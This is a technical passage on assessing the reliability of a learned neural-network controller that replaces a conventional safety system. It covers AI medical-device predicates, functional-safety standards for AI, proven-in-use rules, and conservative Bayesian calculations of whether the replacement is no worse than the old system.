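The FDA has often been more generous. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the ancestry of AI devices that the agency cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components.

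Lee and colleagues (2025) examined recalls more broadly in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls were concentrated among devices without clinical validation.

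Neither study shows that a predicate without AI makes a recall more likely. Showing this would require comparing similar AI devices with different kinds of predicate over the same period. Recalls are also a weak measure of reliability, because they depend on someone noticing the failure. A scanner program that misses a small tumour may leave no sign of the error.

Failure rates can rise unnoticed along a chain of predicates, because each device has to match only the one before it and no comparison is exact. If every device fails 5% more often than its predecessor and the trials are too small to detect the difference, the tenth successor fails 63% more often than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

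Congress has limited the use of devices that change after clearance as predicates. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications, such as retraining, and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A later applicant may use only the version that existed before the planned changes as a predicate, so those changes do not become part of the baseline for later devices.

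### New rules for learned components

In 2024, IEC and ISO published guidance on AI in safety functions as the technical report TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The guidance contains no binding requirements. According to the report, established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

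TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role and by its technology. The roles run from usage level A1, where AI can make decisions inside the safety system, to level D, where it is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. The technology falls into one of three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards leave gaps, but engineers can fill them with additional methods.
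- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

B would be at level A1. The software libraries that run it could be in Class I, but the network itself would more likely be in Class II or III. At level A1 the report allows only offline training during development, so B could not keep learning in the plant.

The report gives some credit for experience. An annex reviews how each technique in IEC 61508's software part applies to AI. One technique bases increased confidence in code translation tools on their past use, and the annex treats it as relevant to AI development. Elsewhere, the report notes that a mature technology usually comes with more experience, which makes its risks easier to identify, but that familiarity can also make people less alert to them.

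That is far from a method for qualifying a neural network as proven in use, and the report's account of machine learning shows why one is hard to devise. Training data replace a written specification, so it is hard to state which function the service record supports. Engineers who add data to reduce one risk may alter the network's response to others. The environment can also drift away from the training data. The old record then describes conditions that no longer hold, and if the operator retrains B to keep up, it also describes a different component.

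A more formal document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. Its first part will set requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard AI, and for AI tools that help design safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the vote and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

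Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin found no finished standard for AI in safety-critical systems (*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, 2026). They avoided the problem by putting their leak predictor at level D, alongside an independent conventional shutdown system.

IEC is revising IEC 61508. Part 1 of the third edition will clarify how AI fits its scope but will rely on outside guidance for the details, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. In its listing for Part 7, IEC announces new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on proven in use. Voting on both parts closes on 13 November 2026, so the 2010 edition still applies.

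ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI safety in road vehicles. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied it to a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. A serious error in the estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a fire. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle function, including any conventional component that prepares data for the model. Unchanged conventional parts can therefore keep their existing evidence under ISO 26262. For the model, Skoglund and colleagues want evidence that the training data were representative, and monitoring in service to check that they still are.

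BMW's engineers found a gap in this arrangement when they developed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for the AI component. The older standards do not explain how to do that for a car that cannot rely on its driver. ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to correct every error they find, but a pedestrian detection system will always miss a few pedestrians.

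The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A manufacturer cannot certify such a component itself, even if it has followed every relevant standard. A long service record with an older conventional component does not remove that obligation. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network like B, whose weights stay fixed after training.

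Aviation authorities are proceeding in stages. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that learn in operation, and proposes to gain experience in less critical uses first. Under this approach, a learned system's own record in a minor role can help it move to a more important role, but the record of the conventional system it replaces is not used in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI to comment in November 2025.

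Nuclear regulators apply their existing rules to machine learning, as the Regulator Task Force's common positions show. A 2024 joint paper on AI by the Canadian, British and US regulators also starts from established nuclear engineering principles. The operator should therefore expect to build a new safety case for the learned controller.

### Does the strict rule waste evidence?

Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that the strict form of proven in use is "too Draconian". After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process engineers want to predict, but it is still relevant. They grant that a small change can sharply reduce reliability, but say this is rare. It is hard to calculate how much relevance the record has lost. Wasting the old record troubles them most where the required reliability is so high that direct evidence will never be enough.

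Ladkin's paper gives a hypothetical example supporting the opposing view. A supplier has a hundred temperature sensors in the field, with more than half a million hours of operation and no dangerous failure. It has to replace a discontinued chip and has excellent evidence that the new one executes every instruction the same way. The next customer's plant is within the sensor's specification but reaches extreme conditions for a few hours every day. The earlier plants reached such conditions only when something had gone wrong, and then they shut down.

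The new chip raises more error signals in extreme heat. When four arrive together several times, the software runs out of space to log them and stops. The shutdowns had always restarted the software before this could happen. After two changes that both looked harmless, the sensor now fails about once every two weeks. SIL 1 allows about one failure in ten years, so the failure rate is roughly 300 times the limit.

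Rare cases like this matter more than their frequency suggests. Suppose a safety system has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and 99 small changes in 100 leave it as it was, while one multiplies the pfd by 300. The average pfd after a change is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0004,

four times the original. Three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the one bad change in a hundred. To rely on the old record, an engineer would need good evidence that bad changes are much rarer than that, and such evidence is hard to find.

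But Ladkin's story also shows that the strict rule can lead a customer to the wrong supplier. The company repairs the sensor, verifies the software thoroughly and collects another half a million hours without a failure, which is enough for SIL 1. A new customer needs SIL 2, which takes three million hours. The customer chooses a competitor that keeps poorer records but has followed the standard's development procedures, since that route to SIL 2 requires no service history. Giving the company's half a million good hours no weight in that comparison makes little sense.

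The objection is therefore strongest when a conventional component has changed slightly and its engineers can trace the effects. Replacing A with B is a much larger change, and the strict rule discards little that could have supported B directly. Retraining B later would be a harder case, because adding ten events to the training data seems like a small change but may alter how the network responds to other events. Replaying the recorded demands would show whether B's decisions on them had changed, but not how it would now respond to an event outside the records.

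## Confidence that the replacement is no worse than the old system

The operator's engineers may be fairly sure, though not certain, that B is at least as reliable as A. Proven-in-use rules have no place for such a belief. Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much it is worth. They wrote it as

P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A) = *c*.

Nobody knows either pfd, so the assessor assigns probabilities to their possible values. If *c* is 0.9, the assessor is 90% confident that B's pfd is no higher than A's. This figure does not specify how much better B might be, or how bad B might be if the belief is wrong.

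### Bayesian inference from a few beliefs

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of values that the pfd could have. If the pfd is *x*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the prior density *f*(*x*) by this factor, and the expected pfd after the tests is

∫ *x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ (1 − *x*)ⁿ *f*(*x*) d*x*.

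The expected pfd is the probability, given everything the assessor knows, that the system will fail on its next demand.

Choosing the prior distribution *f* is difficult. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴", but could hardly defend a complete distribution. This is even harder with two systems, because the prior has to cover every possible pair of pfds.

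*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the choice. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and others. It has four steps:

1. The assessor writes down only the beliefs that the evidence supports.
2. A mathematician considers every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs.
3. Bayes' rule updates each of these priors with the test results.
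4. The assessor claims only the worst of the resulting values.

Suppose the assessor has one belief about a system, namely 99% confidence that its pfd is at most 0.001. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.001 and the other 1% at a pfd of 1, which gives an expected pfd of about 0.011. Once the system has passed a test, a pfd of 1 is impossible. The 1% now does most harm at some lower value *z*, high enough to raise the average but low enough for the system to have plausibly passed. If *S* is the worst-case expected pfd after *n* tests, this value is

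*z* = *S* + (1 − *S*)/(*n* + 1).

After ten tests *z* is about 0.092, and after a thousand it is about 0.002.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's real beliefs are the constraints on the prior, and the worst prior is only a pessimistic reading of them. An assessor can therefore use a worst prior that allows only pfds of 0.001 and 0.002 without believing that the pfd must be one of those values. They also warn that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of evidence and statistical model. For example, the prior that gives the worst expected pfd may not give the worst confidence in an upper bound.

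### The value of 90% confidence before any tests

To begin with, suppose the assessor knows A's pfd exactly and calls it *p*_A. With probability *c*, B is no worse than A, and its pfd is then at most *p*_A. With probability 1 − *c*, B is worse, and its pfd could be as high as 1. The worst-case expected pfd is therefore

*c* × *p*_A + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − *c*(1 − *p*_A).

For *p*_A = 0.001 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.1009. An assessor who is 90% sure that B is no worse than A can therefore guarantee only that B's expected pfd is at most about a hundred times A's. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 10% doubt. Raising *c* to 0.999 still gives 0.002, twice A's pfd. Complete certainty gives 0.001, the same as A's pfd, because B may be only as good as A.

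A pfd of 1 is far too pessimistic for a network that engineers have trained and checked. The assessor has not stated any belief that rules it out, but a few tests of B will rule it out.

### Doubt about A and tests of B

In practice the assessor doesn't know A's pfd either. Suppose the evidence about A gives 99% confidence that its pfd is at most 0.001. The 1% doubt about A and the 10% doubt about the improvement may not overlap, so the probability that A meets its bound and B is no worse than A could be as low as

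0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89.

When both are true, B's pfd is at most 0.001. Before testing, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11, or about 0.111.

Now let B pass *n* tests. The worst prior keeps 89% of the probability at 0.001 and puts 11% at *z*. Littlewood and colleagues give these results for tests of B, and the same formula supplies the untested case at *c* = 0.99:

| Failure-free tests of B | *c* = 0.9 | *c* = 0.99 | *c* = 1 |
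|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Ten tests reduce the worst case at *c* = 0.9 by a factor of more than twenty. After a thousand tests, the worst case is nearly the same whether the assessor was 90% or 100% sure of the improvement. The operator's 2,000 failure-free demands would give a worst case of about 0.00102, just above the target of 0.001.

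A's evidence affects this calculation only through the 0.89. An assessor who was 89% sure for any other reason that B's pfd was at most 0.001 would get the same results. The old evidence can therefore justify a starting belief about B, which tests then have to strengthen.

That starting belief needs much more support than A's service record. The record alone gives an upper bound of 0.14, not 0.001. With that bound, the worst case for B could never fall below 0.14, and the operator would do better to ignore A and rely on B's tests alone. The tighter bound is supported by the files on A's components and design. These files are not direct evidence about B, but without them the claim that B is no worse than A is of little use.

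### Why the worst case never falls below A's bound

After 10,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case expected pfd is still 0.001. A system with that pfd would pass all 10,000 tests only about once in 22,000 attempts, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, so an observer would conclude that B is probably much better.

The calculation cannot reach that conclusion because the assessor believes only that A's pfd is *at most* 0.001 and that B's is *at most* A's. Both beliefs are consistent with A and B each having a pfd of exactly 0.001. The worst prior gives no probability to any lower value, and Bayes' rule cannot give probability to a value that started with none. More tests can rule out B being much worse than 0.001, but under this prior they cannot raise the probability that it is better.

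This is a problem for an operator whose target equals the bound on A, because B's worst case approaches 0.001 from above and never falls below it. The operator needs evidence that the old system was better than the new target. For example, if the evidence gave 99% confidence that A's pfd was at most 0.0005, then at *c* = 0.9 the same 2,000 tests would bring B's worst case down to about 0.00052.

### The chance that the old system is faultless

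Littlewood and colleagues recommend that assessors also say how likely A is to be much better than its bound. In the extreme case, A may have no design faults. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call software "perfect" if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and they apply the idea only to systems simple enough for this to be possible. A compares a temperature with a setpoint, so it may well be simple enough to qualify, although its relay can still stick.

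Let θ be the probability that A is faultless. If A is faultless and B is no worse, B must be faultless too. The probability that both conditions hold is at least *c* + θ − 1, which is 0.4 when *c* = 0.9 and θ = 0.5. The worst prior now has to put 40% of the probability at a pfd of zero, and each failure-free test makes that possibility more likely relative to the others. Littlewood and colleagues found that the worst case falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 such tests and 0.000037 after 10,000. With θ = 0.95, it falls to about 0.000006 after 10,000.

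This works only if θ is greater than 1 − *c*. With 90% confidence in the improvement, the chance that A is faultless must be more than 10%. Otherwise the 10% doubt could cover all the cases in which A is faultless, and the worst case would again stop at 0.001.

Evidence for θ is a problem in itself. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, looked for it in the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Littlewood and colleagues describe the best way to learn this probability as an open question. (If the operator keeps A in service beside B, a belief that A is faultless has a further use.)

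An assessor who accepts *c* = 0.9 and θ = 0.5 has to accept at least a 40% chance that the neural network will never fail in this reactor. Few assessors would believe that of a function fitted to simulated events. Suppose instead that an assessor is sure B has at least one defective region that real demands can reach. Then B can be no worse than A only if A also has a fault, so *c* cannot be more than 1 − θ. Greater confidence that the old trip is faultless, which was meant to remove the floor, therefore lowers the confidence possible in the replacement, and the worst case stays at A's bound.

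### The trap of reusing A's distribution

Sometimes the evidence about A is good enough to specify a complete prior distribution. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might then use A's distribution as the prior for B and update it with B's test results. This seems cautious, because B is at least as good as A.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it can be too optimistic. Their example uses a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for uncertain probabilities. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *n* failure-free tests change it to Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 900, A's expected pfd is 0.000999. If the assessor uses that distribution for B, 100,000 failure-free tests bring the expected pfd down to

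0.9 / (0.9 + 900 + 100,000) ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The worst case consistent with the assessor's actual beliefs is 2.63 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high. The gap grows with testing:

| Failure-free tests of B | Expected pfd if B takes A's prior | Worst-case expected pfd at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 4.73 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ |
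| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ |

A smaller example shows why. Suppose A's pfd is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, and B is certainly no worse. If the assessor gives B the same prior, B's expected pfd is 0.05 before testing. A system with a pfd of 0.1 would almost never pass a hundred tests without a failure, so if B does, that value is nearly ruled out and B's expected pfd drops to about 0.000003.

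But B might have a pfd of 0.01 in the cases where A's is 0.1. B would then be better than A, with an expected pfd of only 0.005 before testing. A system with a pfd of 0.01 has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests, so that pfd is still quite plausible after a run without failures. The expected pfd afterwards is about 0.0027, a thousand times higher than under the other prior. Tests are less likely to reveal a moderately bad system than a very bad one, and B could be moderately bad even if it is certain to be no worse than A.

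If the assessor is less than certain of the improvement, B's expected pfd again has a floor, even with a complete distribution for A. In the same beta example, there is a 10% chance that A's pfd is below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. At *c* = 0.9, the worst prior places all of the 10% doubt there, making B worse than A exactly when A's pfd is below that value. B's expected pfd then never falls below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. A claim of unconditional improvement, which holds with the same confidence whatever A's true pfd is, would rule out this prior.

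### Does the old evidence save any tests?

Littlewood and colleagues use the beta prior for A to compare their results with the classical calculation, which ignores A and finds how many failure-free tests give 99% confidence in a bound on B's pfd. At *c* = 0.9, their approach needs 100,000 tests to reach an expected pfd of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴, while the classical calculation needs only 40,394 for a bound of the same size. At *c* = 1, their approach needs 100,000 tests to reach an expected pfd of 2.63 × 10⁻⁵, while the classical calculation needs about 175,000.

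At 90% confidence, then, bringing in the old system appears to more than double the work. That figure depends heavily on the claim, which in this case lies close to the floor of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Applying the classical formula to their other results at *c* = 0.9 gives a different picture:

| Claimed pfd of B | Tests with the no-worse-than claim | Classical tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 7,100 |
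| 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 19,400 |
| 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 40,400 |

The old evidence saves most of the testing when the claim is modest, but becomes a burden as the claim approaches the floor. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because one gives an expected pfd and the other a 99% confidence bound. It is usually easier to get an average down to a given value than a 99% bound, so some of the apparent saving in the first row comes from the weaker claim.

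Both calculations assume that one test doesn't influence another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this by including a second unknown in their model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If successes and failures cluster completely, a system with a pfd of 0.1 has a 90% chance of passing a thousand tests, because they carry no more information than one, whereas it has practically no chance if the tests are independent. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In their companion paper on correlated tests, they found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence can lose confidence as the system passes more tests, because a long run of passes starts to look like a sign of clustering.

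Simulated reactor trips are less exposed to this problem than most tests, because the system resets after each one. For each failure, engineers must also record whether B missed a real emergency or tripped unnecessarily. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference, which guarantees a worst case only for the evidence that goes into it.

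### Where could *c* come from?

These results do not establish what value an assessor should use for *c*. Littlewood and colleagues had no real case to draw on and chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily, but they suggest several places to look for a better figure.

Programmers fix bugs to make a program more reliable, and experience suggests that they succeed more often than they make it worse. That puts *c* above 0.5, so an assessor can cautiously use 0.5. Even with this value, if the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd was at most 0.001, a thousand failure-free tests would bring the worst-case expected pfd of the repaired program down to about 0.0013.

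The argument does not cover a change from A to B, but it might cover a retrained B if someone collected statistics on how often retraining lowers a network's overall pfd. Salako and Muhammad count further training, or even a changed decision threshold, as a significant update. Their results for one version do not apply to the next without a model that accounts for the change.

The assessor could also start from a component that meets its specification more reliably than the old one. *c* is then the confidence that the specification correctly states what the plant needs. The half-closed valve is a reason to doubt this for B. A high score on simulated events would not raise *c* much if those events came from the same incomplete list.

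Engineers have a better argument that the new system is no worse if they keep the old one and add a monitoring channel that catches some of its failures. The combined system should fail less often, although the added channel may introduce a design fault of its own. The operator cannot use this argument if the learned controller replaces the old system entirely.

Formal analysis could support *c* if a program searched the possible behaviour of both systems and found a lower pfd for the new one. The remaining doubt would be about whether the analysis was correct, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating it from statistics on how well such verification tools perform. For B, those statistics would have to come from similar networks.

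The operator could instead run A and B side by side, but this gives little evidence about which is safer when both are reliable. If both pass the same 4,600 simulated demands, the operator has good evidence that each has a pfd below 10⁻³ but no evidence about which pfd is lower. Any tests that do help to set *c* cannot also count among the *n* tests of B, because that would use the same evidence twice.

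A recent application shows that the problem is still far from solved. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. Only the environment changes, as with the Ariane 5 software. In the numerical example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer, and the paper sets *c* at 0.9, a figure "motivated by" that reduction.

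The reduction does not lead to 0.9, or to any other number. Suppose the car fails with probability *a* in an adverse scenario and *o* in an ordinary one, in either season. The winter failure probability exceeds the summer one by

(0.14 − 0.09) × *a* − (0.91 − 0.86) × *o* = 0.05 × (*a* − *o*).

Summer is therefore safer whenever adverse scenarios are harder for the car, whether their share falls by five percentage points or by one. The value of *c* should reflect confidence that these scenarios are harder and that each kind of scenario is equally dangerous in both seasons. The second condition might not hold if the summer sun is low. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave finding a firmer basis for *c* and dealing with changes to the car's own software to future work.

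The saving in their example is also modest. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the summer probability is at most 10⁻³. Including 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to about 89.9%. Those winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as roughly 120 summer ones would. Further winter driving would add little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much it can contribute.

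### What the model is good for without a value for *c*

Littlewood and colleagues concede that their results may be too conservative to use directly in a safety case, and that an assessor may have to turn to a more optimistic model. They also point out that an assessor who has no value for *c* can work backwards, starting from someone's optimistic claim and calculating how much confidence in the improvement it would need.

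Suppose the operator argues informally that B is a better design, that A's pfd is 0.001, and that B can therefore start work with a claimed pfd of 0.0011, which allows 10% for uncertainty. With no tests of B and no other beliefs about it, the claim requires

*c* = (1 − 0.0011) / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.9999.

The inspector can now ask what evidence makes the operator 99.99% sure that the network is no worse than the trip it replaces. If the operator answers that B has already passed 2,000 tests, most of that confidence comes from the tests, and the inspector should examine how well they represent real demands.

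## Why the form of the improvement claim matters

The calculations so far used A's evidence only to set beliefs about A's pfd. Salako and colleagues also count A's failure-free runs directly, just as they count tests of B. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that B's pfd is at most a required bound *p*. The answer depends on which of two similar beliefs the assessor holds:

- I am 95% sure that B is no worse than A.
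- Whatever A's pfd is, I am 95% sure that B is no worse than A.

The improvement claim can take two forms, the plain no-worse-than claim that Littlewood and colleagues used and *unconditional improvement*. A long clean record for A raises confidence in B towards a limit under unconditional improvement, but can eventually destroy that confidence under the plain claim.

### How a good record can count against the replacement

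The example in the 2021 paper is a self-driving car that has driven in one city without a fatal accident and will now move to another. A and B are the same car in the old city and the new one, but the mathematics would be the same for two systems in one place. The company wants to show that the probability of a fatal accident per mile in the new city is at most 10⁻⁸, roughly the American rate for human drivers. Its design goal is 10⁻¹⁰. The company holds three beliefs:

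- It is 90% sure that the car meets the design goal in the old city, and 90% sure that it does so in the new one.
- It is 95% sure that the car is no worse in the new city than in the old.
- It is certain that the probability is at least 10⁻¹⁵ in both, because hardware can always fail catastrophically.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the worst prior that fits these beliefs has only four points:

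| Case | A's true probability | B's true probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.85 |
| A always fails, B meets the goal | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 |
| Both just miss the target | just over 10⁻⁸ | just over 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |
| A is nearly perfect, B just misses | 10⁻¹⁵ | just over 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |

These weights agree with everything the company believes. B is worse than A only in the last row, which has a weight of 5%. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the chance that A would have driven so many miles without a fatal accident. Before the car has driven at all in the new city, the formula that Salako and colleagues derived gives these results:

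| Clean miles in the old city | Confidence that B meets 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.895 |
| 10 million | 0.899 |
| 460 million | 0.941 |
| 10 billion | 0.862 |
| 100 billion | 0.001 |

Driving the first mile without a fatal accident lowers confidence because it rules out the case in which A always fails, and B was good in that case. For the next few hundred million miles, confidence rises as the case in which both miss the target becomes less plausible. A car with a 10⁻⁸ probability of a fatal accident per mile has about a 1% chance of driving 460 million miles without one.

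After that, the record starts to count against a car that merely meets its design goal. Such a car has a 37% chance of driving ten billion clean miles, while a nearly perfect one is almost certain to do so. The evidence therefore favours the last row of the prior, where A is nearly perfect and B misses its target. The two cases in which B misses have equal weights here, so the turning point comes at about

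*n* = ln((*p* − ε)/ε)/*p* = ln 99/10⁻⁸ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁸ miles,

where ε is the design goal. If the company had the 90% belief about the old city only, the peak would move to 5.3 × 10⁸.

The same formula gives an awkward result for the reactor trip. Suppose the design goal is 10⁻⁴, the required bound is 10⁻³, and the assessor has the same 90% and 95% beliefs, with no lower limit on either pfd. A's thirty demands without a failure reduce confidence in B from 0.900 to 0.896. Confidence returns to 0.900 only after about 150 failure-free demands, or 150 years of service, and peaks at only 0.925 after about 2,200 demands.

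A weak improvement claim is even less useful. If the assessor is 90% sure that each system meets its goal but only 80% sure that B is no worse than A, the 80% does not appear in the formula, and A's record can only lower confidence in B.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior belief that B must be inadequate if A is extremely good. Experience would not normally support this prior, but the company's three beliefs do not rule it out. Salako and colleagues suggest that an assessor who encounters such a prior should look for a belief that the analysis left out, or for a mistake in turning the evidence into mathematics. The prior may also be an extreme version of something quite plausible, in which case the assessor cannot justify excluding it just because the result is unwelcome.

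Something like it is plausible for a learned replacement. If A is a simple comparator with the right setpoint, it may be close to perfect, and matching it will be difficult for a network fitted to simulated events. If A misses some fast rises in temperature, B has room to do better. As the evidence for A improves, an assessor could therefore reasonably become less sure that B is no worse than A. B might still meet a target of 10⁻³, but the assessor would need separate evidence about B to show that it does.

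### Improvement whatever the old system's pfd

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, replaced the plain claim with a stricter condition. For every interval *I* of possible values,

P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A, given that pfd_A is in *I*) = φ.

Here φ is the confidence in improvement, which the previous section called *c*. Under this condition, failure-free operation of A never changes the assessor's confidence that B is no worse. In the car example, by contrast, that confidence fell from 95% to 86% after ten billion miles.

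The condition has to hold for every interval, however narrow. In the 2021 paper, requiring it in only three ranges of A's pfd barely moved the peak, from 4.60 × 10⁸ to 4.75 × 10⁸. Within the lowest range, the worst-case prior could still place all of the doubt at the smallest pfd values.

Under unconditional improvement, this can't happen. As A's clean record grows, the probability moves to the lowest values of pfd_A that the prior allows, and these are at or below the design goal ε. With probability φ, B is no worse than A there, so its pfd is at most ε. With probability 1 − φ, it is worse and could be just above *p*. The worst prior therefore has only two points that matter, and *n* failure-free tests of B change their weights in the usual way. For an endless record of A, the confidence that B's pfd is at most *p* is at least

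φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With φ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁴ and *p* = 10⁻³, the limit can be compared with the confidence an assessor would have from B's tests alone, starting from 90% confidence that B meets its design goal:

| Failure-free tests of B | B's tests alone | With an endless clean record of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.979 |
| 2,000 | 0.982 | 0.991 |

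Both columns come from the same formula, with 0.9 in place of φ for B's tests alone. An endless record of A thus lets the assessor start from odds of 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Each clean test of B multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − *p*), or about 1.0009, so the difference is worth

ln(19/9) / ln(1.0009) ≈ 830 tests of B.

In this example, A's record can replace at most about 830 tests, however long A runs without a failure. If the assessor were only 90% sure of the improvement, the record would replace none.

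Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect φ to be the larger number in many practical cases, because adding a safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, whereas learned systems quite often fail more than their developers would like. They also note that if φ is at least as high as the confidence a regulator requires, A's record could in theory remove the need to test B in operation. The case for relying on that record would then depend entirely on the argument for φ.

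Later work has extended the method. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, studied unconditional improvement and found that it gives less pessimistic claims than earlier forms in a wide range of practical situations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, also allowed for the possibility that a design has no faults. They found that experience from before a change helps most when there is little experience from after it, and that the benefit depends on the strength of the analysis behind the no-worse-than claim.

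The 2022 theorem covers only the limit, and the reactor trip's service record is far from it. Thirty demands without a failure would raise an assessor's confidence that A itself meets 10⁻⁴ only from 90% to 90.2%. A hundred identical trips with thirty years of service each would have had about 3,000 demands in total. If none had failed, confidence in A would be 99.3% and the limit would be a fair guide, but most protection systems don't have that many identical copies.

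### An unchanged car in another season

The winter and summer example from the previous section, in which 1,000 winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, uses the plain claim.

The figures that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report look slightly too high. Suppose the car has driven 200 clean summer scenarios and none in winter. A prior with 80% of the probability at 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³ fits their stated beliefs about summer and can be combined with winter values that fit their other beliefs. It gives 82.7% confidence, so the reported 84.4% can't be the worst case. With 1,000 winter scenarios added, the 2021 formula gives 84.7%, but they report 89.9%. By that formula, the winter driving replaces about 160 summer scenarios, which is still the same order of magnitude as their 120.

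Their calculation stops at 1,000 winter scenarios. With more winter driving, confidence under the 2021 formula would peak at about 86% after 2,200 scenarios, then fall to 76% after 10,000. Even at the peak, the winter record would replace only about 260 summer scenarios.

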